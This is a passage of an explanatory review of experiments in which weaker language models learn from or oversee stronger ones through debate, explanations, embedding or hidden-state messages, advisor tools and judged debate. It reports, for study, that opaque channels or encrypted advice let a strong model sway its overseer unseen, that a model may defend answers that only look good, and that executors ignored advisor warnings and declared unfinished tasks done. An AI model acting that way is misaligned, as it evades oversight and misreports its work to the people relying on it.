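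The improvement lasts only while the examples are in the prompt, because LLaMA-7B's weights did not change. Storing the improvement in the weights requires training.

All these models are old. Meta released the first LLaMA models in early 2023, and LLaMA-7B solved fewer than 10% of the GSM8K problems by itself. Llama-8B, a later model of about the same size, solved 87% in the panels that Nilayam and colleagues studied. A student model that can barely do the task may gain little from an explanation that would help a stronger one, so these effect sizes may not apply to current models. The experimental design is more useful than the numbers, and few later debate experiments test whether a gain carries over to new questions.

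### Separating the answer from the reasoning

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) removed parts of the messages in debates among three copies of the same model. They tested three open models, each with roughly eight to ten billion weights. When a peer disagreed with the receiver, the researchers gave the receiver the peer's full response, only its final answer, only its reasoning, or nothing from the peer. They then measured how far the receiver's preference moved from its own answer toward the peer's.

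With Qwen3.5-9B, the peer's answer alone multiplied the odds of that answer over the receiver's own by about 1.8, and the reasoning alone multiplied them by about 3.7. On the logarithmic scale that Batra and colleagues used, reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined effect for Qwen3.5-9B and 60% for Gemma-4-E4B. Full responses therefore carry more weight than their final answers alone, which partly answers an objection to the experiments with scripted peers, where a one-line reason added almost nothing to a wrong answer.

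But "reasoning alone" meant the response without its last line. A solution that reaches a total of 595 still contains that number after the final answer line is removed, so some of the influence credited to reasoning probably came from the answer. Saha and colleagues had checked a sample of their explanations for stated answers, so their result is less likely to have this problem.

It is also unclear whether the receivers evaluated the reasoning or just found it persuasive. If they evaluated it, one might expect reasoning to matter most on questions with a demonstrable answer. But with Qwen, reasoning made up 72% of the combined effect when the question was about safety and 70% when it was about values, compared with 66% when it tested knowledge. Models seem to give an argument about as much weight when the answer can't be verified as when it can.

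The receiver also responds to the stated source of a message, not only to its argument. When Batra and colleagues swapped the labels so that a peer's response appeared as the receiver's own earlier opinion, with the text unchanged, the odds shifted toward that response by a factor of two to four. Describing the peer's record on similar questions as strong rather than poor also made its answer more attractive.

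### Decisions made while reading

In debate transcripts, receivers often explain why they changed their answers. In the treasure chest example, one copy ends by writing that it agrees with the other's solution. A model may write such a sentence after its answer is already settled, so the sentence doesn't prove that the model checked the working.

To find out when receivers decide, Batra and colleagues made them choose an answer right after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. Among receivers that went on to change their answer, this early choice already matched the new answer in 65% of cases for Qwen, 52% for Llama-3.1-8B and 49% for Gemma. Among control copies that changed their answer after reconsidering it without seeing any peers' messages, the figures were only 22%, 35% and 13%, respectively.

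This result shows that a receiver's written explanation is poor evidence of how it reached its new answer. Anyone who wants to know whether a weak model has understood a strong one therefore has to look at what the weak model can do afterwards. The result doesn't prove that the receivers copied, because a language model could in principle follow a short argument as it reads, without writing anything down. The test also left out questions with numerical answers, where written working probably matters most.

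The effect on the groups looks more like copying than checking. Debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote over the first answers for two of the models, and for the third the difference was within the margin of error. Yet in all three, the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 points higher than among agents that had reconsidered alone. Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as a number of effective voters:

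effective voters = 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × correlation)

The correlation measures how much the three agents tend to be right or wrong on the same questions. They count as three voters when it is 0 and as one voter when it is 1. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, they counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reconsidered alone. Agreement after debate is therefore little better evidence than one model's opinion.

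These panels had no member stronger than the others, and the measurements cover influence more than accuracy. A weak model might give even more weight to reasoning it could not have produced itself, or it might be unable to follow the reasoning and rely on the answer instead.

### Partial solutions to hard problems

*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models could pick up another model's unfinished reasoning and complete it. Models struggled to use the partial solutions on problems they solved in at most one of eight attempts by themselves. To check whether the other model's style was confusing them, the study repeated the test on problems that each model already solved in all eight attempts. Fifteen models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights completed those partial solutions correctly 98% to nearly 100% of the time. Unfamiliar reasoning did not confuse them, so their difficulty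 on the hard problems came from the remaining mathematics.

This fits the small gain on GSM8K in the experiment by Saha and colleagues, where LLaMA-7B received only the first step and improved by less than three points. In the debate panels on competition mathematics, by contrast, receivers saw complete solutions and accepted most of the right answers that a stronger peer offered. The models and problems differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the gain in such panels comes from the later part of a message, which includes the answer. A weak model can apparently recognise or adopt a complete solution even when it can't finish one itself.

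### Deleting sentences from messages

Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, tried to measure how much each part of a message contributes to a group's accuracy. They ran five kinds of multi-agent system, each with three copies of one model, on mathematics, general questions and code. GPT-4o sorted every sentence the agents wrote into five categories: answers, reasoning, checks of earlier work, references to another agent, and statements that an answer hadn't changed. Chun and Ahmed then reran the systems with one category masked in every message.

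They conclude that reasoning is critical, and the largest loss supports this. Without reasoning, accuracy in mathematics fell by 18.6 points in a system where agents with different roles speak in turn, but rose by 18.1 points in a similar system without roles. With the general-purpose version of the model, accuracy averaged over all five systems fell by about one point in each of the three subjects.

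Removing the answers had a clearer effect. With the same model, it raised accuracy in mathematics by 8.4 points on average. In the two systems that most resemble the protocol of Du and colleagues, accuracy rose by six to eight points without the answers and fell by one to two points without the reasoning. Agents that can't see each other's answers have to work out their own, which may be why they did better.

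These numbers may be unreliable. The system without roles started at only 35% in mathematics, while the systems closest to ordinary debate scored 63% with the same model, so deleting text may have made up for a fault in its set-up. The results for rare sentences are also hard to believe. In one system, masking sentences saying that an answer hadn't changed reportedly raised accuracy by 35 points, although only 0.05% of responses contained one. Masking so little text could not change that many answers, unless the gain was measured only on the few affected questions.

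Chun and Ahmed also told agents to include reasoning, a check and a reference to earlier messages, and had them rewrite responses that left any of these out. Systems then correctly answered an average of 4% to 30%, depending on the model and subject, of the questions they had failed both with their full messages and with a category masked. A second attempt at a failed question sometimes succeeds anyway, and Chun and Ahmed did not rerun the questions without these changes for comparison.

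Messages can contain useful information besides answers and arguments. In *Debate Only When Necessary* (2025), agents also shared confidence scores. Without these scores, Llama-3.1-8B lost about three points on StrategyQA. A receiver that can't follow an argument may still benefit from the other agent's confidence score, if the score is honest and roughly accurate.

### A game in which the answer is forbidden

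*Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) uses a word-guessing game in which one model describes a secret word and another guesses it. Both lose if the describer reveals the word, so the guesser can't copy the answer and has to work it out from the description.

| Describer | Llama-8B guesses correctly | Llama-70B guesses correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 67% | 75% |
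| Llama-405B | 74% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82% | 83% |

Llama-8B did better with each describer down the table. It was eight points behind the larger listener when Llama-70B described the words, but only one point behind with Gemini. A good description can apparently make up for a weak listener. The test had only 100 words, so small differences in the table mean little, but the rise from 67% to 82% is substantial.

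This result may not reflect a benefit of stronger speakers. The two Llama describers differ mainly in size, but the experiment did not rank Gemini against them, and Gemini's descriptions were shorter and more precise. All three describers knew the secret word, so they differed in how well they explained it. The pattern did not appear on two other tasks. Llama-8B scheduled meetings successfully 29%, 23% and 30% of the time using information from the same three speakers. As the moderator of a debate, it chose the right side in 51%, 55% and 50% of cases.

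The experiment was mainly meant to let listeners interrupt a speaker once they had heard enough. Listeners that decided by themselves when to interrupt did it badly, and Llama-8B's average success in the guessing game fell from 74% to 50%. In meeting scheduling, listeners interrupted after about sixteen tokens in 87.6% of cases, though a typical message was almost four times as long. GPT-4o had a similar problem when asked to rate its own understanding of a description, mostly reporting good or full understanding even when its guess was wrong.

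Training a listener to recognise when an interruption would be useful restored Llama-8B's success rate to 74%, with 24% fewer tokens than uninterrupted conversation. Untrained models, though, seem to be poor judges of whether they have understood a message, which matters for an agent that must decide by itself when to stop listening or ask for more.

### Whether words are the bottleneck

So far, the strong model has communicated only in text. At each position, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, but it writes only one token, and the text doesn't show how probable the others were. If this loses important information, a weak model might gain more from a message that carries more information than text.

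Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, built such a message. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Their method, CIPHER, sends an average of all the embeddings, weighted by the probabilities:

message at position *t* = sum over all tokens *i* of (probability of *i* at position *t*) × (embedding of *i*)

Suppose the sending model gives 60% probability to 9 as the next digit and 40% to 6. A written message would usually contain "9". The CIPHER message contains 0.6 times the embedding of "9" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "6", so a receiver that has reason to prefer 6 can detect that the sender also gave it some probability. The receiver takes these vectors as input instead of text, and neither model's weights change.

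Pham and colleagues report gains of 0.5 to 5 points over debate in ordinary words. With two copies of LLaMA2-70B, accuracy rose from 81.1% to 85.0% on arithmetic and from 64.8% to 66.0% on GSM8K. Each test had 200 questions, so the GSM8K gain amounts to two or three questions. The idea behind the method has better support. The models kept nearly all the benefit when they sent averaged embeddings only at positions where they were uncertain, but accuracy fell sharply when they sent them only where they were already confident.

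The most relevant experiment for transfer paired LLaMA2-70B with LLaMA-65B, an older model that is much weaker at arithmetic. LLaMA-65B's accuracy rose from 32.5% to 60.5% when the models debated in words, and from 35.0% to 62.5% when they used CIPHER. These are gains of 28 and 27.5 points, with a PGR of about 0.7 in both cases. CIPHER's final score is higher only because the first answers were slightly better. At least for this pair, the richer messages helped the weaker model no more than plain text did.

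To test the limits of a partner's influence, Pham and colleagues also paired each receiver, LLaMA2-7B or LLaMA2-70B, with a partner that always gave the true answer, and then with partners that sent nonsense or the answers to other questions. The unhelpful partners could lower the 7B model's accuracy but did little harm to the 70B model, which suggests the stronger receiver was better at ignoring bad messages. The always-right partner gives an upper limit on the benefit of debate, but this test can't distinguish learning from copying.

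The results of Saha and colleagues give another reason to doubt that words are the main constraint. On StrategyQA, Flan-T5-Large scored 63% with its teacher's explanations and 82% with explanations that people had written. LLaMA-7B scored 69% with the teacher's and 81% with the human ones. The people had an advantage because they knew the right answers. Even so, the small models could take in far more through ordinary text than their teachers had put into it, so the content of the explanations was mostly what held them back.

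### Passing on internal states

CIPHER uses only the probabilities at the end of a model's computation. Before that, the text passes through many layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. In *Augmenting Multi-Agent Communication with State Delta Trajectory*, Tang, Su and colleagues (2025) sent some of this information along with the words.

1. As the sender writes each token, a program records how much its hidden state has changed since the previous token.
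2. The receiver gets the sender's text as usual.
3. When the receiver reads a token, the program adds the recorded change to the receiver's own hidden state for that token, at one to three selected layers.

If *h*(*i*) is the sender's hidden state at token *i*, the program adds *h*(*i*) − *h*(*i* − 1) to the receiver's state at the same token. Tang and colleagues use this difference because the full state also reflects the sender's own instructions and context, which might interfere with the receiver's. In their tests, sending full states worked less well than sending differences, and sometimes less well than sending words alone. The table shows the average accuracy of two-agent debates on four sets of problems in mathematics and logic.

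| Model | One agent | Words | CIPHER | Words and state changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.9% | 55.1% | 55.9% | 59.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7% | 43.3% | 39.5% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.8% | 72.1% | 69.6% | 76.0% |

State changes added two to five points to debate in words. CIPHER did worse than words in eight of the twelve combinations of model and problem set, so its advantage seems fragile. CIPHER may have done worse partly because Pham and colleagues had tuned the randomness of each model's output to suit it, while Tang and colleagues used the models' default settings in these debates.

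The benefit was smaller when agents mainly had to exchange facts. In another test, two agents each held half of the documents relevant to a question and had to ask each other for information. State changes improved most results by only about a point, though Llama gained five points on StrategyQA. This is roughly what one would expect if words convey facts well but lose some of the sender's reasoning.

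None of this shows that internal states help a strong model teach a weak one, because all the agents were copies of the same model. The method needs identical models because the same numbers would mean something different inside another network, and the lists might differ in length. Different models would need a learned translation between their internal states. CIPHER is less restrictive but still requires a shared vocabulary. LLaMA-65B and LLaMA2-70B divide text into the same tokens, so each sender could average the receiver's embeddings in place of its own, but models from different developers often divide text differently. Both methods also need access to the models' internals, which rules out most commercial systems, whereas ordinary text has none of these requirements.

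Text also lets people check what one model has told another. Pham and colleagues point out that a program can translate a CIPHER message back by finding the nearest token to each vector, but this keeps one token per position and discards the alternatives that CIPHER was meant to add. With state changes, people can read all the words and still miss whatever else influenced the receiver. If the exchange is meant to help a trusted weak model oversee a stronger one, this is a lot to give up for a few points of accuracy, because the strong model could affect its overseer's judgment in ways the transcript doesn't show.

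## A weaker agent that consults a stronger advisor

Most questions in the debate and teaching experiments have a short answer, so one message can contain everything the weak model needs. But in a long task, such as fixing a bug in a large program, a model has to find the relevant files, write a change, run tests and respond to whatever goes wrong. A stronger model can't write all of this out in advance without doing the task itself. Developers can instead let a weaker model (the executor) do the work and consult a stronger one (the advisor) along the way.

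The executor has to turn advice into many separate actions, so copying an answer is rarely enough. The system also has to determine when to consult the advisor, and the executor has to act on the reply. These two problems barely arise in a debate panel, where every agent reads every message on a fixed schedule.

### Anthropic's advisor tool

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (April 2026) introduced a commercial version of this arrangement, a tool that lets a cheaper Anthropic model, Haiku or Sonnet, consult the larger Opus.

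1. The executor works on the task, using tools such as web search and reading the results.
2. When it reaches a decision it can't reasonably handle, it calls the advisor.
3. The advisor reads the record of the work so far and sends back a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, typically 400 to 700 tokens long.
4. The executor carries on with the advice in front of it. The advisor never uses tools or writes anything for the user.

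According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Advisor tool*, the executor chooses only when to call the advisor, and the system forwards the whole transcript without a question from the executor. A weak model therefore doesn't need to explain what it has misunderstood, which it may be unable to identify. The advisor can reason at length before it replies, but the executor receives only the finished advice.

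People can't always read the advice a stronger model gives. When Claude Opus 5 is the advisor, the developer receives the advice in encrypted form, while the older Opus 4.8 returns plain text. Encryption makes the exchange harder to oversee, as does passing on internal states.

Anthropic reports that on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Haiku 4.5 answered 19.7% of the questions correctly by itself and 41.2% with Opus 4.6 as its advisor. Haiku with the advisor scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone but cost 85% less per task. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming problems in nine languages, Sonnet 4.6 gained 2.7 points from the same advisor, and its cost per task fell by 11.9%.

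The footnotes show that the two Sonnet runs differed in more than the advisor. Sonnet alone used adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason before it acts. With the advisor, Anthropic turned thinking off and added a prompt it had written for coding tasks. Turning thinking off probably saves money and may lower accuracy, while the prompt may raise it. So neither the 2.7 points nor the 11.9% measures the effect of the advisor alone. The Haiku comparison isolates the advisor better, because thinking was off in every BrowseComp run and Haiku didn't get the coding prompt. Haiku tried each of the 1,266 questions only once per run, but chance is very unlikely to explain a difference of 21.5 points on that many questions.

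The comparison lacks a same-model control, in which Haiku would be advised by another copy of Haiku. *ADVISD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) ran that kind of control with other models on BFCL-v3, a test of using software tools over several turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 54.9% alone and 60.4% with a copy of itself as advisor, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash went from 57.8% to 59.2% in the same comparison. These gains are much smaller than Haiku's, but they suggest that some of the benefit of a stronger advisor would remain if the advisor were no stronger than the model it advises.

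### When executors ask

In its own tests, Anthropic found that executors tend to consult the advisor too rarely on coding tasks. A reminder early in the task raised the share of tasks that Haiku completed by about 7 points. The same reminder had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly lowered Opus's results.

Consulting the advisor too early can also hurt results. On tasks where the executor normally first called the advisor at its seventh turn or later, scores were 3 to 4 points lower with a reminder at the second turn. An advisor consulted that early has little to read, and the call may replace a better-timed one. A stricter prompt, under which Haiku had to consult before changing any file, raised its coding results by about 7.5 points but lowered its accuracy on a web-browsing test by about 4. Anthropic gives few details of these tests, but they cast doubt on whether one instruction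 about timing suits every kind of task.

### ARIA's 24 situations

In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) had a small separate program called ARIA make the decision instead of the executor. The executor was Gemini 3 Flash, and the advisor was Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model from the same family.

ARIA can consult the advisor before the executor's next instruction, when progress has stalled and the system is about to make a new plan, and just before the executor submits its work. It can do so at most four times per task. The advisor reads the task and the full record, then replies with an assessment and recommended next steps. If the advisor judges a finished solution to be off track, the executor gets one more round to revise it before submitting.

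ARIA ignores how confident the executor sounds, because earlier research found that language models are bad at locating their own mistakes. It doesn't read the transcript either. It reduces the situation to three facts:

- how far the task has come (the first decision point, the second or third, any later one, or the check before submission)
- what the latest evidence looks like (no output yet, output without an error, or an error)
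- whether the advisor has already given advice on this task

With four, three and two possible values, these make 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 states. For each state, ARIA keeps a table with two numbers, the average result after consulting and the average result after staying silent. It calculates a result when the task ends:

result = (1 for success or 0 for failure) − price × (number of consultations from that point on)

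On the software tasks, each consultation lowered the score by about 0.03. With two consultations still to come, a task therefore scored 0.94 if it succeeded and −0.06 if it failed. Leaving aside its effect on later consultations, a consultation raises the expected score if it increases the chance of success by more than about three percentage points.

While ARIA was learning, it made 40% of its decisions at random at first and 10% later, so that it tried both options in most situations. Sowietzki and colleagues ran it through about 150 attempts at some 50 practice tasks, then froze the table. On new tasks, ARIA looks up the current state and picks the option with the higher number. Neither language model's weights change.

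### The share of the gap that advice closed

Sowietzki and colleagues tested ARIA on 50 new tasks from SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported bugs in real software), 50 from Terminal-Bench 2.1 (varied command-line work) and 40 from the telecom part of τ²-bench (customer service). They ran each set three times. The table shows the share of tasks completed, and the last column gives the cost of one run on SWE-bench.

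| Who decides when to consult | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | τ²-bench | Cost, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (executor alone) | 18.0% | 21.3% | 72.5% | $11.48 |
| Fixed rule: first point only | 24.0% | 24.0% | 70.0% | $10.90 |
| Chance | 28.0% | 30.7% | 85.8% | $17.33 |
| The system's own coordinating model | 29.3% | 30.0% | 87.5% | $15.77 |
| Fixed rule: every point, up to four | 34.0% | 35.3% | 87.5% | $21.39 |
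| Fixed rule: start, end and stalls | 41.3% | 34.7% | 83.3% | $21.50 |
| ARIA | 48.0% | 34.7% | 93.3% | $22.09 |
| Stronger model does the whole task | 62.0% | 51.3% | 98.3% | $45.90 |

On SWE-bench, the capability gap is 62.0 − 18.0 = 44 points. ARIA's advice closed 30 of those points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 30 ÷ 44, or 68.2%. PGR was 44.4% on Terminal-Bench and 80.6% on τ²-bench.

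Using the stronger model for everything gave the best results on all three benchmarks, so the reason to use advice instead is to save money. ARIA reached 48% on SWE-bench for $22. Giving a random 68% of the tasks to the stronger model and the rest to the weaker one would reach the same score for about $35. More sophisticated ways of dividing the tasks didn't do better. RouteLLM, which picks one of the two models before work starts, completed 30.0% of the tasks for $25. AutoMix lets the weaker model finish, checks the result, and has the stronger model redo tasks that look wrong. It completed 52.0% but cost $60, more than using the stronger model alone.

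It's less clear how much of the recovered gap comes from the advisor's knowledge. Sowietzki and colleagues ran the executor at a low reasoning effort and the advisor at a high one, so some of the 44 points may come from the advisor's longer reasoning. They didn't test the executor with more reasoning time, or with a copy of itself as advisor.

### Timing against amount

A learned policy could succeed only because it requests a good amount of advice. To test this, Sowietzki and colleagues replaced ARIA with a weighted coin toss at every decision point, with the weight set to keep the number of consultations about the same. On SWE-bench, the executor received advice 2.53 times per task with random timing and 2.78 times with ARIA. It completed 28.0% of the tasks with random timing and 48.0% with ARIA. The difference of 0.25 consultations per task can hardly explain the 20-point gap, and results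 varied by only two to four points between runs.

The evidence is weaker on the other benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, ARIA scored four points higher than random timing, less than the variation between runs, and the fixed rule of consulting at the start, at the end and at stalls did as well as ARIA. On τ²-bench, ARIA's lead was 7.5 points, but the random version consulted the advisor 12% less often.

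On SWE-bench, ARIA mainly learned to ask for a check before submitting, and just over half of its consultations came at that point. Because ARIA had made some choices at random during training, Sowietzki and colleagues could estimate the effect of consulting in a given state. When the executor's output had no errors and it had not yet received advice, consulting before submission raised the chance of success by an estimated 54 percentage points, with a margin of error from 15 to 85. Advice given only at the start raised success from 18% to 24%, which is within the variation between runs.

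This seems to conflict with what Anthropic tells the executor in its suggested prompt, which is that the advisor adds most of its value on the first call, before the executor has settled on an approach. Anthropic also recommends a final check, and its models and software are different, so both could be right. But in the bug-fixing experiment, the stronger model was clearly more useful as a reviewer than as a planner. In customer service, by contrast, ARIA made 82% of its consultations in the middle of the task.

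Consulting at every point may have done poorly because the executor ran out of calls, rather than because it had too much advice. Tasks on SWE-bench had between five and six decision points on average, so a rule that always consults would often have used up its four calls before the final check. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the limit to ten, the same rule completed 54.7% of the tasks for about $28. That was more than ARIA completed, gave a PGR of 0.83, and still cost far less than using the stronger model alone. Good timing on SWE-bench therefore mainly saves money, and someone willing to pay a quarter more could consult every time. On τ²-bench, though, the higher limit lowered the success rate.

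ARIA's table also varied a lot between training runs. Sowietzki and colleagues trained it three times per benchmark, and the nine resulting tables differed on most states. In eight of the nine, however, the agent consults the advisor before submission when the output shows no error and the advisor has already helped once.

Language models are bad at deciding for themselves when to consult an advisor. The coordinating model in these experiments could see the full record of the task and ask for advice at any point, but it called the advisor only about 0.4 to 0.6 times per task, mostly in the final third. Anthropic also found that executors ask too rarely, and untrained listeners in the word-guessing game misjudged when they had heard enough.

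### Advice that the executor ignores

Even when advice came at a better time, the executor didn't always act on it. Sowietzki and colleagues had a language model sort the failed attempts by their main cause. When the executor worked alone on SWE-bench, 86% of the failures came from poor checking of its own work. With ARIA, that share fell to 34%. In 58% of the remaining failures, the executor had received relevant advice but hadn't acted on it.

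That is about 45 of the 150 attempts. If following the advice had made all of them succeed, the executor would have completed 78% of the tasks, far more than the 62% the advisor completed alone. Many of these attempts would therefore probably have failed anyway, because the advice was incomplete or the executor couldn't carry it out.

The classification is somewhat uncertain because the advisor model itself did the sorting and might be biased toward blaming the executor. A human check of 40 failures matched its classification in 35 cases, but in only seven of the ten from ARIA. The check did support the main point, because in every case where the advisor's last message had said that the work was off track, the executor had received the message, corrected nothing and declared the task finished.

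This much resistance is surprising, because receivers in the mathematics panels accepted most of the correct answers that a stronger peer offered. One possible reason is that following advice takes an executor more effort. A receiver in a panel can adopt an answer by writing it down, whereas an executor may have to take apart a solution that appears to work. The executor ignored advice most often at the final check, which is also where ARIA sent advice most often. On τ²-bench, where acting on advice may only mean taking a different next step with a customer, the executor ignored less than 7% of the advice.

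Anthropic tries to deal with this in its suggested prompt, which tells the executor to give advice serious weight and warns that passing its own test doesn't show the advice is wrong, since the test may not cover the problem the advice addresses. The executor may depart from the advice if a step fails in practice or a source contradicts a specific claim. If its evidence conflicts with the advice, it should raise the conflict in another call instead of silently switching. This is a sensible middle course between ignoring an advisor and obeying it, and an executor that follows it could still catch some of a stronger model's mistakes. Anthropic doesn't report the effect of this wording alone. The prompt that raised Haiku's coding score by 7.5 points included both this wording and the rule about consulting before any change.

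The weaker agent can also be trained to use an advisor. Sowietzki and colleagues describe SWE-Protégé, a 2026 method by Kon and colleagues that trains a small software agent to recognise when it needs an expert's help and to act on the guidance it gets. Because this changes the small agent's weights, any gain comes partly from the training, and measuring how much the messages still contribute would require testing the trained agent without its expert.

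A developer can also leave the executor unchanged and train the advisor to give advice that executors will use. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with four billion weights, by rewarding it according to whether the agent it advised succeeded. They trained it alongside a single agent on questions that require several facts, but it also improved three other models and helped on different kinds of tasks. The skill of giving usable advice apparently carries over between executors. It also doesn't seem to require a large model, which raises the question of whether the advisor has to be stronger than the executor.

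### Small advisors for stronger executors

In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual roles by training small open models to advise much more capable commercial ones, whose weights outsiders can't change. In one task, the models calculated a person's tax bill from a financial profile and the full filing instructions. The advised model made a first attempt, the small advisor commented on it, and the advised model revised its answer. The advisor received a reward when the revised figure was correct, and training made rewarded kinds of advice more likely.

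Asawa and colleagues trained the tax advisor with GPT-4.1 mini as the executor to keep costs down, then paired the advisor with the stronger GPT-5.2, whose accuracy rose from 67.2% to 85.6%. The test had only 25 problems, so the gain is about four or five more correct answers in a typical run.

Agrawal and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, to advise Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table compares small advisors before and after training. All figures are percentages of tasks completed correctly, except the translation scores, which measure similarity to a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

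| Task | Executor | Alone | Untrained small advisor | Trained small advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculation | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8 | 52.0 | 76.8 |
| Translation from Kalamang | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Tool use (BFCL-v3) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57.8 | 56.1 | 67.8 |
| Tool use (BFCL-v3) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.9 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

Before training, the small advisors did not help, and their advice on taxes did considerable harm. This matches the debate panel results, where a weaker peer brought almost no gain. After training, the same small models did help, so the improvement must have come from the training. On tool use, they gave better advice than a copy of the executor did.

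Training taught the advisor things about the task that the executor didn't know. In the clearest example, Asawa and colleagues gave imaginary users hidden preferences, such as a favourite length for a review, and the advisor worked these out from its rewards. GPT-5 could then satisfy preferences it had no other way of knowing. With Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, the advisor added 12.7 points to GPT-4o mini's score but only 1.6 to that of GPT-5, which already scored 46.2 without help. Training the advisor brought no significant gain on the mathematics problems of MATH-500. Asawa and colleagues conclude that the advisor had nothing to learn there that the executor didn't already know.

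Some of what an advisor learns concerns the executor itself. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that searches for flights reliably but sometimes guesses the passenger's identification number when it makes a booking. Advice about searching is correct but useless to this agent, while a reminder to look up the number prevents a failure. Their method, AdviSD, tries to learn mainly from corrections of the useful kind:

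1. After an imperfect attempt, a separate model reviews what happened and proposes better advice for particular moments.
2. For each of those moments, the advisor model estimates how probable the executor's recorded response was with the advice it had received, and how probable without it.
3. If the two estimates are close, the advice probably made little difference, and AdviSD drops the correction. It also keeps corrections for moments when the advisor wrongly said nothing.
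4. The advisor learns from the corrections that are left, as well as from whether each attempt succeeded.

Choosing corrections this way scored 67.8% with Gemini and 63.1% with Claude, while choosing the same number at random scored 62.9% and 60.6%. The advisors also helped executors from the other company, but less than advisors trained for those executors did. Their advice therefore seems to address both the task in general and the habits of one model.

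Koyluoglu (2026), in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, similarly argues that capable agents often miss details of how to do a particular kind of specialised task. For example, someone might ask a financial research agent for a company's revenue by product when the company publishes only percentages, and an agent that doesn't know this may report its own estimates. Koyluoglu collected such failures from graded practice tasks and had a model that could see the grades write advice that would have helped. Koyluoglu then trained an advisor with eight billion weights to produce this advice from the question alone. With the advisor, the finance agent's success rate rose from 52.9% to 56.6%. This was slightly above the 56.0% it reached at a higher effort setting, and it cost 37% less.

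In all of these experiments, the small advisor's knowledge came from graded tasks, hidden preferences and the executor's own mistakes. The advisor stored this knowledge in its weights and delivered it as messages, but it did not pass on greater ability. PGR doesn't apply, because the advisor's solo score doesn't cap the executor's score.

The results also qualify the rule from the debate panels that gains depend on how far the peer is ahead. A sender must have information that the receiver lacks, and a higher score on the same task is only a rough sign that it does. Scores worked well as a sign in the panels because the weaker peers had not been trained on the task. A model that has been trained on the task can improve a stronger one even if it is still weaker at the task overall.

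## A weak judge who reads a debate between stronger models

The peers and advisors in most of these experiments were trying to help, but an overseer can't count on that. A strong model may defend a wrong answer because it is mistaken, or because its training rewarded answers that only look good. A weak model that sees only that model's argument has to find the flaw by itself. In judged debate, a second strong model has an incentive to find the flaw and point it out.

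Suppose a strong model presents a 200-line calculation with one false line. The judge can check a single line but cannot follow the whole calculation, so it would not find the error alone. If the opponent objects to line 137, the judge has to check only that line. If the first model defends the line with a further argument, the opponent can attack one step of that argument, and the dispute shrinks until the judge can settle it.

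Debate works only if, as Irving and colleagues assumed, a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Otherwise the judge would have no way to choose between two confident stories. The judge must also be able to follow the argument that exposes the lie, which here means seeing that line 137 is false once someone points to it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) points out that the theory's guarantees apply only to models that have finished training on the debate game, whereas most experiments just prompt ordinary models to argue.

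### Debaters with a text the judge can't read

Khan and colleagues gave debaters an information advantage over the judge by hiding a text from the judge. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test, and were about science fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. They kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly but fewer than half of those given 45 seconds did. Two debaters read the story and argued for three rounds, one for the right answer and one for the most tempting wrong answer. The judge saw only the debate. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly.

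For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, called a consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Judge | Alone | With one consultant | With a debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |

For language models, debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between judging without the story and judging with it. For people, it closed 28 of 29 percentage points, but the 89% accuracy for people with the story comes from a broader set of questions and probably understates how well they could do on these. If they could reach 100% with the story, debate would have closed 70% of the gap.

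The results also support the idea that truth has an advantage in debate. Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by generating up to 32 drafts of each argument and keeping the one that a model without access to the story found most convincing. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. When judges heard from a single consultant instead, they became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive.

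Much of this advantage came from the quotations. Judges did best when debaters could only quote, worse when they could both quote and argue, and worst when they could only argue, so on balance the arguments helped the wrong side. When people misjudged a debate, the most common cause, present in 67% of cases, was that the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly. The debaters largely gave the judge evidence from the story, which a program had already confirmed was genuine.

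The strongest judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was also the model used for the best debaters, so it could reason about the story but did not have access to it. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became considerably less accurate when debates ran beyond two rounds.

### Debaters who only reason better

When Khan and colleagues tested debate without hidden text, on questions from MMLU and other tests, Claude 2 did no better judging debates between GPT-4 debaters than answering alone. One reason was that debaters assigned a wrong answer often conceded, because their training had made them reluctant to argue for falsehoods.

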